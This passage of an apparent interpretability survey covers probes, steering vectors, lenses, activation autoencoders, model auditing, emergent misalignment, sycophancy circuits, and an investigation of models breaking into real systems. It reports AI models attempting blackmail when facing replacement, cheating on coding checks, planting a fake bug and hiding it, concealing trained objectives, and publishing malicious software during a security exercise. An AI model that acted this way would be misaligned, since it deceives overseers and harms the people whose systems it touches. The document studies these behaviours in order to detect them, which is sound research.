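In a two-dimensional example, flattering replies average (3, 1) and plain ones average (1, 1), so their difference v is (2, 0). The point halfway between the averages scores 4, so the probe labels anything above 4 as flattery. If the flattering replies in the sample were also longer, and the second coordinate tracks length, their average might instead be (3, 3). Then v would be (2, 2) and the threshold would be 8. A long, plain reply at (1, 4) would score 10 and be labelled as flattery, while a short, flattering one at (2.5, 1) would score 7 and be missed. Testing the probe on more replies from the same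 source wouldn't expose the mistake, because length and flattery go together there.

Even an accurate probe may detect information that the model encodes but never uses. Steering tests whether a direction in the model's activations has a causal influence, but it doesn't show which components write to or read from that direction, or how much the model relies on it without steering.

The persona vectors method (2025) automates this procedure for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it needs only a plain-language description of a trait. A pipeline uses the description to produce two contrasting groups of activations, and the persona vector is the difference between their means. Developers can then monitor the trait, or subtract the vector to suppress the trait if further training has introduced it by accident. Later researchers used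 the same pipeline to make ten vectors, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions, and combined them to control several traits at once.

A vector for "sycophancy" is easy to get this way, but any ambiguity in the label carries over to the vector. It may mix agreement with praise, which Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer separately. A behaviour can also depend on more than one direction. Researchers first described refusal as a single direction and later found that it involves several.

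### One emotion vector, many behaviours

Steering can also show that one representation affects behaviours that seem to have little in common. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this in Anthropic's chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies, to reduce confounds like the one in the flattery example.

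To check that the vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words, the team changed only the dose in a message from a user who has taken Tylenol, feels great and wants more. When the dose rose from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user sounded equally cheerful in both versions.

The team then steered the model in two tests, using vectors 5% as long as a typical activation. In the first, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The team used an earlier version of the model here because the final one recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. In the second, the model has to write a function that sums a list faster than Python can. It can cheat with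 a formula that works for the lists used to check the function but fails on others.

| Steering | Attempts blackmail | Cheats on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Small changes also had large effects across seven impossible coding tasks. When the team increased the strength of "desperate" from −10% to +10%, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%.

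Adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. When one user claimed to paint events before they happened, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory, while the model steered with "loving" called the paintings a gift. A developer who added "calm" to prevent blackmail and cheating would therefore probably get more flattery as well. Calling any of these vectors "the blackmail direction" or "the sycophancy direction" would be misleading, because they affect more than one behaviour.

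Blackmail rates need to be read alongside the transcripts. Adding a little of the "angry" vector to the model increased blackmail, but adding more reduced it, apparently because the anger disrupted its planning. At the highest strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, which the graders didn't count as blackmail. The rate alone might therefore have suggested that strong anger made the model safer. Transcripts don't always reveal the model's internal state either. In one coding example, steering with the "desperate" vector led the model to cheat without any sign of desperation in its text.

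Steering shows that these vectors can change the behaviours, but there is less evidence about their role in unsteered runs. The team compared six versions of the blackmail prompt, running each 50 times. Versions that activated "desperate" more strongly tended to produce more blackmail, but the correlation was imperfect.

A further experiment shows that a probe can score well on data like its training data and still be wrong. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to know whether the model represents a character's emotion continuously, even while the character is talking about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or had no reason to mention it. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it chose the right emotion from 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents its activations were very weak,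 and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

The original vectors seem to track whichever emotion matters for the next stretch of text. Their values at the colon just before the model's reply correlated at 0.87 with their values during the reply, compared with 0.59 for their values at the end of the user's message. The choice of token therefore matters when studying an entangled behaviour, because a vector that is inactive at one position may still have affected the reply from another.

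### Reading activations as words

Probes detect only what the researcher thought to look for, while a lens turns any activation into a ranked list of words. The simplest version, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally produces the logits after the last layer. This works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones, where the model represents the same concepts along different directions. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a linear map to predict the model's final output, but it tends to show the final answer at every layer instead of the steps that lead to it.

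In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how small changes at a middle layer affect the end of the model:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

readout at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and W_U is the matrix that produces the logits. The derivative is a Jacobian, and each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final residual stream changes with one coordinate at layer ℓ. The average covers 1,000 text samples, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. On a single prompt, the Jacobian also reflects how the model is using a concept in that prompt. Averaging removes much of that effect and leaves the words that the activation would generally make the model more likely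 to say, now or later.

In an invented model with two dimensions, the final layer uses the first coordinate for "spider" and the second for "ant". A middle-layer activation is (1, 2), so the logit lens ranks "ant" first. The Jacobian has rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) on one prompt, and (0, 4) and (1, 2) on another, so the average Jacobian has rows (0, 3) and (1, 1). Multiplying this average by the activation gives (6, 3), so the J-lens ranks "spider" first.

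On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this representation, the team swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

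Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. The "spider" direction might instead already contain some "8", so that the animal swap just exchanges one answer for another, but then both swaps should work at the same depth.

The best combination of about 25 lens directions never explained more than 10% of the variation in activations. To see what the rest contributes, the team used a difference of means to build a separate vector for each unspoken concept, then split it into a part that lens directions can express and a remainder. The lens part held only 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the team also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original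 values. This is strong evidence that the lens finds representations that matter for this kind of reasoning.

### What the lens can miss

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The team argues that the representations found with the lens function similarly, but takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. The more useful finding for explaining behaviour is that some tasks depend on these representations and others don't.

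In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout during all of these tasks, so a word can appear there without affecting what the model is doing.

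A model can also use information that never appears in the readout. When the model had to continue a text with line breaks at the right width, the lens showed no character counts, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the team asked for the length of a line, counts appeared and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A lens may therefore miss mechanisms like the counting curve that researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could go unnoticed in the same way if training has made it automatic enough.

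They also tested the lens on honesty, which is much closer to an entangled behaviour than counting legs. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one, then tested it without interruptions. In the first test, an agent had failed to find a software bug, planted a fake one, and had to summarise its progress. The second test gave the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Another model graded the replies from 0 (open about the deception) to 1 (fully deceptive).

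| | Invented bug | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, ethics-related directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, ethics-related directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the readout. In the first test, removing the directions for 176 such words undid most of the improvement and did not affect the original model, so those directions probably carry the effect of the training. In the second test, removing 63 directions undid only about half of the improvement and also made the original model more deceptive, so the result is less clear.

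Most of the lens's readouts in the first third of the layers are meaningless, and researchers sometimes find words they can't interpret in later layers too. These failures are visible, but researchers can more easily miss it when a readout omits a concept because no single token names it, or shows the right words without the relations between them. If a readout contained "user", "wrong" and "agree", the model might represent the user as wrong, or as thinking that the model is wrong.

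Other researchers have had mixed results with the lens. Neel Nanda replicated some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he concludes that the method is finding something significant inside models, whether or not it resembles a global workspace, but warns against reading too much into explanations made after the fact. *J-Lens*, a post on LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, so the method may not work on every model.

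### Improving the average

The original J-lens gives every position in its text samples equal weight, including positions with very noisy gradients. If three kinds of position give values of 1.0, 1.2 and −9 for one entry of the Jacobian, their average is about −2.3, which has the wrong sign for two of the three.

In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, from a project led by Kola Ayonrinde. It groups the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights:

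J_ℓ = Σ_c w_c J_ℓ,c

In practice, the weighting mostly removes the clusters that give poor readouts. In the example, the entry becomes 1.1 if the third kind of position gets a weight of zero and the other two get equal weights. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the original.

The J++ lens also follows *R-Lens* in replacing ordinary gradients with relevance propagation, the idea behind the relevance patching that Arora and colleagues used on neurons. This reduces the errors that build up on the way back through the layers and makes early-layer readouts clearer. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words, which makes a readout look cleaner whether or not it is more accurate. Better evidence of its accuracy comes from Anthropic's tests, where it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens and the R-lens.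 It is still limited to single tokens, and a better average can't reveal a mechanism that bypasses these representations.

### Explanations in full sentences

A language model can describe relations that a list of words leaves out. Researchers can train a model to answer questions about an activation inserted into its prompt in place of a word. They sometimes call the trained model an activation oracle. The training questions are ones they can already answer from the text that produced the activation, such as what instructions the system prompt contained.

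*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out the main weakness of this approach. Researchers can train an oracle only on questions with known answers, which often excludes the questions they most want to ask. For example, nobody can label thousands of activations according to whether the model privately considered the user wrong. An oracle may answer such a question anyway, but researchers would have to trust that what it learned from other questions carries over.

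Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for labels by using two models, both built from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Together they form a natural language autoencoder, and training minimises the reconstruction error:

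loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − mean activation‖²

If the loss is 0.15 and the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.5, the descriptions explain 70% of the variance.

The verbaliser initially wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word, so the team began with a simpler task. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised snippets of text. The verbaliser learned to write each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that helped the reconstructor, with a penalty that kept the wording readable. The final versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

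For a causal test, the team returned to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the line break after "grab it" suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The team edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results as a steering vector:

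Δ = reconstruction(edited description) − reconstruction(original description)

steered activation = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering succeeded only about half the time and some endings were odd. The test shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a relevant change in behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because a strong push towards "mouse" might displace "rabbit" even if the model had not planned "rabbit" at that point.

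The biggest risk is that a description includes plausible but false details. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, for example, the description might say that the text names a particular king when it doesn't. Nothing in the loss requires the description to be true. Naming the wrong king may even improve the reconstruction, if the activation for that king resembles the one for the dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are false, and that claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes.

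A variance figure of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the statements are true, and it doesn't show what the unexplained 30% contains. If a behaviour depends on something in that 30%, the description may omit what the behaviour depends on without any sign of the gap.

Readers can easily catch invented details about the text by comparing them with the text, but they can't check claims about what the model believes this way. Some descriptions suggested that a model suspected it was being tested but hadn't said so. As expected if the claims were accurate, they appeared more often on test transcripts than on conversations with real users, and less often after the team rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This supports using the method to detect general patterns, but any single description could still be wrong.

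A similar check could work for sycophancy. A researcher could keep the user's tone the same, vary whether the user's sum is correct, and count how often the verbaliser's descriptions mention a mistake. If they mention one just as often when the sum is correct, they are probably based on the tone.

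## Explaining dispositions and long reasoning

A disposition is a tendency that shows up across many topics, such as flattering users or pursuing a hidden goal. Explanations of dispositions differ a lot in strength. The strongest is a mechanism, which is an account of which parts of the model carry which information, and in what order. The next is a mediating representation, a feature or direction that researchers can change to alter the behaviour, although they may not know what produces it or how it takes effect. The weakest is a correlation, a signal that tends to accompany the behaviour. So far, researchers have found several mediating representations for dispositions but only a few partial mechanisms.

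### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues challenged four teams to find an objective that the researchers had trained a model to conceal. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. Three teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

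Finding an objective is different from explaining what in the model produces it. An exercise like this is also a poor way to measure what interpretability adds, because a team can't repeat it once they know the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, and Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong and writing code that passes only the tests used to check it. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents about the model, and trained the models not to confess in two ways.

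The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With conversation alone, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote varied openings and the audited model continued them as plain text.

Tools that read or steer activations had mixed results. On the group of models that was easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Overall, steering models towards honesty cut success to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

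Even a relevant readout helped only sometimes. In a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by itself and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. In a model that cheated on coding tests, the features gave a useful clue by pointing to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

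The autoencoder readouts are correlational. Auditors use them to choose what to ask the model, and its answers provide most of the evidence. The results also depend heavily on how researchers made the test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical tasks and found that audits without access to model internals succeeded more often on models that stated their bias more often (correlation 0.79). Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

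### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change a disposition that nobody intended to change. Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after further training on insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice about topics such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

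To find out what the training had changed, the team compared the model's features before and after it, a technique called model diffing. They first trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on one middle layer of GPT-4o. For each feature, they then calculated

change = average activation after training − average activation before training

They averaged over 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features they considered most interesting on this measure, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment with at most 10% of answers incoherent.

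The feature with the strongest effect responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained versions. Its average change also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character is more likely to give bad car advice, so training on such advice strengthens that character. That character is also more likely to recommend robbing a bank, which would explain why the model's behaviour changes so broadly. Reinforcement learning provides some further support. Rewarding bad advice also made OpenAI's o3-mini broadly misaligned, even though the model received only a score for each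 answer, which is very little information from which to build a new character. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

The team chose its features after seeing which models had become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares interventions on them with interventions on random sets of the same size. This is better evidence that the training uses something the model already had.

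Another problem is that training on medical advice strengthens medical features whether the advice is good or bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares the misaligned model with one trained on harmless data from the same domain. Suppose a medical feature rises by 2.0 in both models, while a persona feature rises by 0.8 in the misaligned model and 0.1 in the harmless one. The difference is 0 for the medical feature and 0.7 for the persona feature, so only the persona feature distinguishes the two models.

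A single persona doesn't account for all the misaligned behaviour. Adding the "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce its factual accuracy, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. Models trained on different bad data misbehaved in different ways, and no model's behaviour matched the effects of any one feature.

The "toxic persona" feature can also become more active without any visible misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but the tests didn't detect misalignment until 25% were bad for health advice and 75% for code. The feature may therefore be useful as an early warning, but a rise in its activation isn't enough to produce the behaviour.

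The persona features are therefore mediating representations. Wang and colleagues think that explaining how these features interact with one another and with the prompt may require circuits. They describe their case as fairly easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could detect it, and the extra training was brief.

### How a stated opinion changes an answer

The best mechanistic study of sycophancy covers only one form of it, agreement with a user's wrong answer. Earlier work had found attention heads that predict this behaviour. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), for example, trained a linear probe on each head and steered the model with the resulting directions. But the user's opinion and the model's answer are the same in a sycophantic reply, so a probe might succeed because a head encodes either one.

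Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, separated the two with a third prompt. They used four-option science questions and kept those that the model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. An example with helium as the right answer shows the design:

| Prompt | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Plain question | (D) Helium |
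| The user believes the answer is (B) | (B) Hydrogen |
| No opinion, but the labels B and D are swapped | (B) Helium |

The answer's letter changes in both of the altered prompts, but only one of them contains an opinion. The team replaced the final token's residual stream in each altered run with its value from the plain run, one layer at a time. They measured

recovery = (patched difference − altered difference) / (plain difference − altered difference)

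Each difference is the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the new one. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer.

In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the run with swapped labels had almost no effect before layer 17, where recovery jumped, so the model seems to retrieve its answer from about that layer onwards. When the prompt contained an opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12. Information about the opinion therefore reached the final token several layers before the model settled on an answer.

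The researchers then patched individual heads. Heads from layer 17 onwards tended to have similar effects in both comparisons, with a correlation of 0.85, so they probably retrieve answers whether or not there is an opinion. In earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and a few heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Probes could easily read the user's wrong answer from these "opinion heads" but were much worse at reading the correct answer. In Llama, ablating a small set of them removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In the Mistral and Gemma models they tested, the opinion was spread over more heads.

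In this partial mechanism, the opinion heads write a signal about the user's preferred answer at the final token, and later heads then retrieve that answer instead of the correct one. The mechanism also extends beyond multiple choice. On trivia questions without lettered options, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same. The heads also carried the opinion when the user described the wrong answer without naming it.

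These heads don't explain why the model gives in to every kind of pressure. If the user asks only "Are you sure?", they haven't given a preferred answer for the heads to carry forward. Chen and colleagues found that a different set of heads then suppressed the model's original answer and promoted a new one. So sycophantic agreement on factual questions has at least two mechanisms, and neither accounts for excessive praise. The team studied only questions on which the model gave in, so the results don't explain why it resists on others.

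### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

A model that agrees with a false claim might fail to detect the error, or might detect it and agree anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues for the second explanation, using twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output changed between right and wrong user opinions, and again by how much it changed between true and false statements about different subjects.

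Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads, and 13 of them were in the top 15 on both lists. Two random lists of 15 would share about one. Across the twelve models, the median overlap was 67%. Ablating the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging factual statements only went from 69% to 70%. The heads seem to carry a signal that something is wrong, which helps the model resist the user.

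By contrast, ablating Chen's opinion heads made models less sycophantic. A model's answer might therefore depend on whether a signal for the user's opinion outweighs a signal that the opinion is wrong. Confirming this would require testing both sets of heads in the same model.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is uneven. Qwen3 8B judged statements with 50% accuracy both before and after ablation. Guessing would give the same result on a true-or-false task, so this isn't evidence that the model kept an ability. In the 70-billion-parameter models, ablating the shared heads did not show that they were necessary. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, which is plausible, but heads that mattered little would also produce this result. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B. This is evidence about the direction, but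 it doesn't show which heads the model needs.

The shared signal is best described as a mediating representation, with a traced circuit in some of the smaller models. Its top heads overlap with those most active when a prompt instructs the model to lie, by 25% to 74% across seven models. Pandey uses "lying" to refer to a signal that separates true statements from false ones, and makes no claim about intent. The signal can also persist when a model's behaviour changes greatly. Sycophancy fell tenfold between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta trained further from the same base, but most of the shared heads remained.

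### Why one forward pass is not enough

A circuit explains how a model gets from a fixed text to its next token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token it samples becomes part of the input for the next. The chance of a given final answer therefore depends on all the texts it might write on the way:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer given that reasoning)

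Suppose a model checks its arithmetic in 60% of its attempts at a problem. It gets the right answer in 90% of the attempts where it checks and 40% of those where it doesn't, so its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%. If a researcher removes a component that prompts the model to check, accuracy falls to 40%.

A circuit for the last token would miss this component. It would probably show attention heads copying a number from the end of the reasoning. That explanation might be accurate, but it wouldn't show why the number was wrong. The important step came earlier, perhaps by hundreds of tokens, when the model skipped the check.

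A researcher has to compare many patched runs with many normal runs, because even two normal runs diverge by chance. With 100 runs and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is still about 4.6 percentage points, so detecting small effects takes far more runs.

### Testing sentences by resampling

One solution is to intervene on the written reasoning and study whole sentences instead of model components. A simple test is to stop the model after each sentence and force it to answer. But some necessary steps always come late, and the forced answers are wrong until then, so the test can make every earlier sentence look unimportant.

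*Thought Anchors* (2025) instead goes back to just before a sentence and lets the model write the rest again, many times. If the new sentence means the same as the old one, the comparison reveals little, so the method concentrates on replacements with a different meaning. *Thought Branches* (2025) defines the resulting measure as

importance of a sentence = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original)

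A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below the median.

In a hypothetical example, the model answers "A" 90% of the time after the original sentence and "B" otherwise. Half of the replacements are paraphrases, which also lead to "A" 90% of the time. The other half change the meaning and lead to "A" 50% of the time. If a researcher uses all the replacements, "A" appears 70% of the time and the sentence's importance is about 0.15. Using only the replacements that change the meaning gives 0.51.

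*Thought Anchors* concludes that sentences that organise the reasoning at a high level tend to steer what follows. They are good candidates for closer study because a researcher can trace how the model wrote one influential sentence instead of tracing thousands of tokens.

A removed idea may also come back. If researchers delete "I should check the units" and the model writes the same thing three sentences later, the first sentence will look unimportant even though the idea was essential. This resembles self-repair, but it happens in the text. *Thought Branches* therefore counts how many interventions it takes to keep an idea out, and adds a stricter measure based on reasoning in which the idea never appears. Such reasoning may be unusual in other ways too, so the stricter measure could also reflect those differences.

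These tests show that sentences have causal effects, but they don't identify a mechanism or a representation inside the model. They also don't show which components produced a sentence or which ones later used it.

### Finding the components behind reasoning errors

*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated sampling to study a model's internals. Its "error circuit" is a set of parts whose removal corrects the model's mistakes while preserving its correct answers, whereas an ordinary circuit is a set of parts sufficient to reproduce a behaviour. Each part of an error circuit is a single output of a weight matrix in an MLP layer.

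The search begins with problems that the model got wrong. Another language model makes small corrections to each answer, and the researchers train a mask that switches off some units to make the corrected text more likely. During this search, the model predicts each token from the corrected text before it. In normal use, the model continues from its own text, including any early errors, so the search can miss units that keep an error going after it first appears.

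The second stage lets the masked model write several answers to each problem. It rewards each one for a correct result and good reasoning, then compares it with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then adjusts the mask to make the better answers more likely. If all four answers fail equally, every advantage is zero, so the method relies more on the corrected text. Finally, the researchers switch units back on if the model does nearly as well with them on.

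They tested two models, each on five groups of similar school mathematics problems. Ablating less than 1% of the candidate units raised accuracy to between 76% and 95%. As a control, they applied the same training to random starting circuits of the same size. On the four problem groups where they ran this control, it averaged at most 13.5% accuracy, compared with at least 90% for the circuits that the method found. This is strong evidence that it matters which units are removed.

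Those accuracy figures include the problems used to find the circuits, so rephrased problems are a fairer test. For each model, the table gives the groups with the smallest and largest gains on rephrased problems.

| Model and problem type | Original problems, before and after ablation | Rephrased problems, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, tracking a changing quantity | 1% → 91% | 17% → 25% |
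| Qwen3 8B, working back from repeated increases | 0% → 91% | 0% → 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, converting scales | 36% → 92% | 35% → 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, percentage risk | 6% → 95% | 26% → 92% |

Every circuit helped on rephrased problems, but the average gain was only 15 percentage points in Qwen, compared with 46 in Llama. Much of what the method found in Qwen therefore seems tied to the wording of the original problems.

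It is also unclear how much the repeated sampling contributed. After the researchers retrained only the selected units on a mixed set of errors, Qwen scored 91% on a standard test with units selected by the full method and 87% with units selected by the first stage alone. The full method also removes unnecessary units, so sampling may not explain the whole difference.

The error circuits are sets of mediating components. Liu and colleagues show that removing these components corrects errors, but they don't show what the components compute or how they lead to a mistake. Removing a component might fix an error it didn't cause, for example by making the model reason more carefully in general.

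### Anthropic's investigation of real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public repository. It wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that its environment was simulated. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted that such statements showed what the models believed. For the September assessment, it investigated whether Mythos 5's statements reflected the model's internal state and what had caused its behaviour.

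The researchers first checked whether the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each step in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion at only about 1% of the steps. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but something in the preceding context biased its interpretation.

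They then edited the transcript and resampled what came next. Adding stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. An unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from continuing by its original route. Evidence that the target was real therefore changed the model's actions only when it left almost no room for doubt.

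The model's own recent actions also affected whether it stopped. It stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that momentum from these actions contributed to the biased reasoning.

For internal evidence, the team used natural language autoencoders and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The reasoning referred to a simulated environment at 234 steps. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. With the template lens, words such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

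Both results are correlations, and Anthropic treats them as only weak evidence of unspoken doubt. The autoencoder's descriptions can contain made-up details, and the difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small. It would help to know how often the autoencoder describes a simulated environment as real.

The team also looked for signs that the model was rationalising when it answered questions about possible harm. It found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers that described the actions as harmless and the environment as simulated. But a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise an answer that argues for continuing, and so add nothing to what the text already contains.

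A similar analysis of an internal research model found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target but then carried on. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where it chose to stop. If those were only the 15 remaining answers from the same test, the same rate would produce fewer than one signal on average, so finding none would be very weak evidence of a difference between the two groups.

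Resampling gave a clearer result for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that it had permission. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it acted against the target (67% of runs instead of 69%). A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and in most of those runs the model only read data. The same kind of harmful act therefore had a different immediate cause in each model. Mythos 5 dismissed evidence that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 accepted the evidence but didn't question whether it had permission.

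These experiments identify causes in the text the models read, but not the model components that produced their responses. The investigation also found no single root cause in training. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared during Mythos 5's reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued. Another version of the model, trained on a wider range of exercises that teach appropriate boundaries, reasoned with less bias, so the lack of such training probably contributed.

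Anthropic could not determine whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, but both are reliable evidence only if the model reports its reasons accurately. The researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and reading the activations more accurately wouldn't resolve that disagreement by itself.

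## Checking that an explanation is true

Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers understand a network's decisions if they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They treat validation as a separate step, after splitting the model into parts and describing what each part does. Validation matters because an experiment can have a clear causal result and still support the wrong explanation. A reviewer can begin with quick tests of what is in a circuit, then check whether the method would do equally well where there is nothing to find.

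### Sufficiency and necessity

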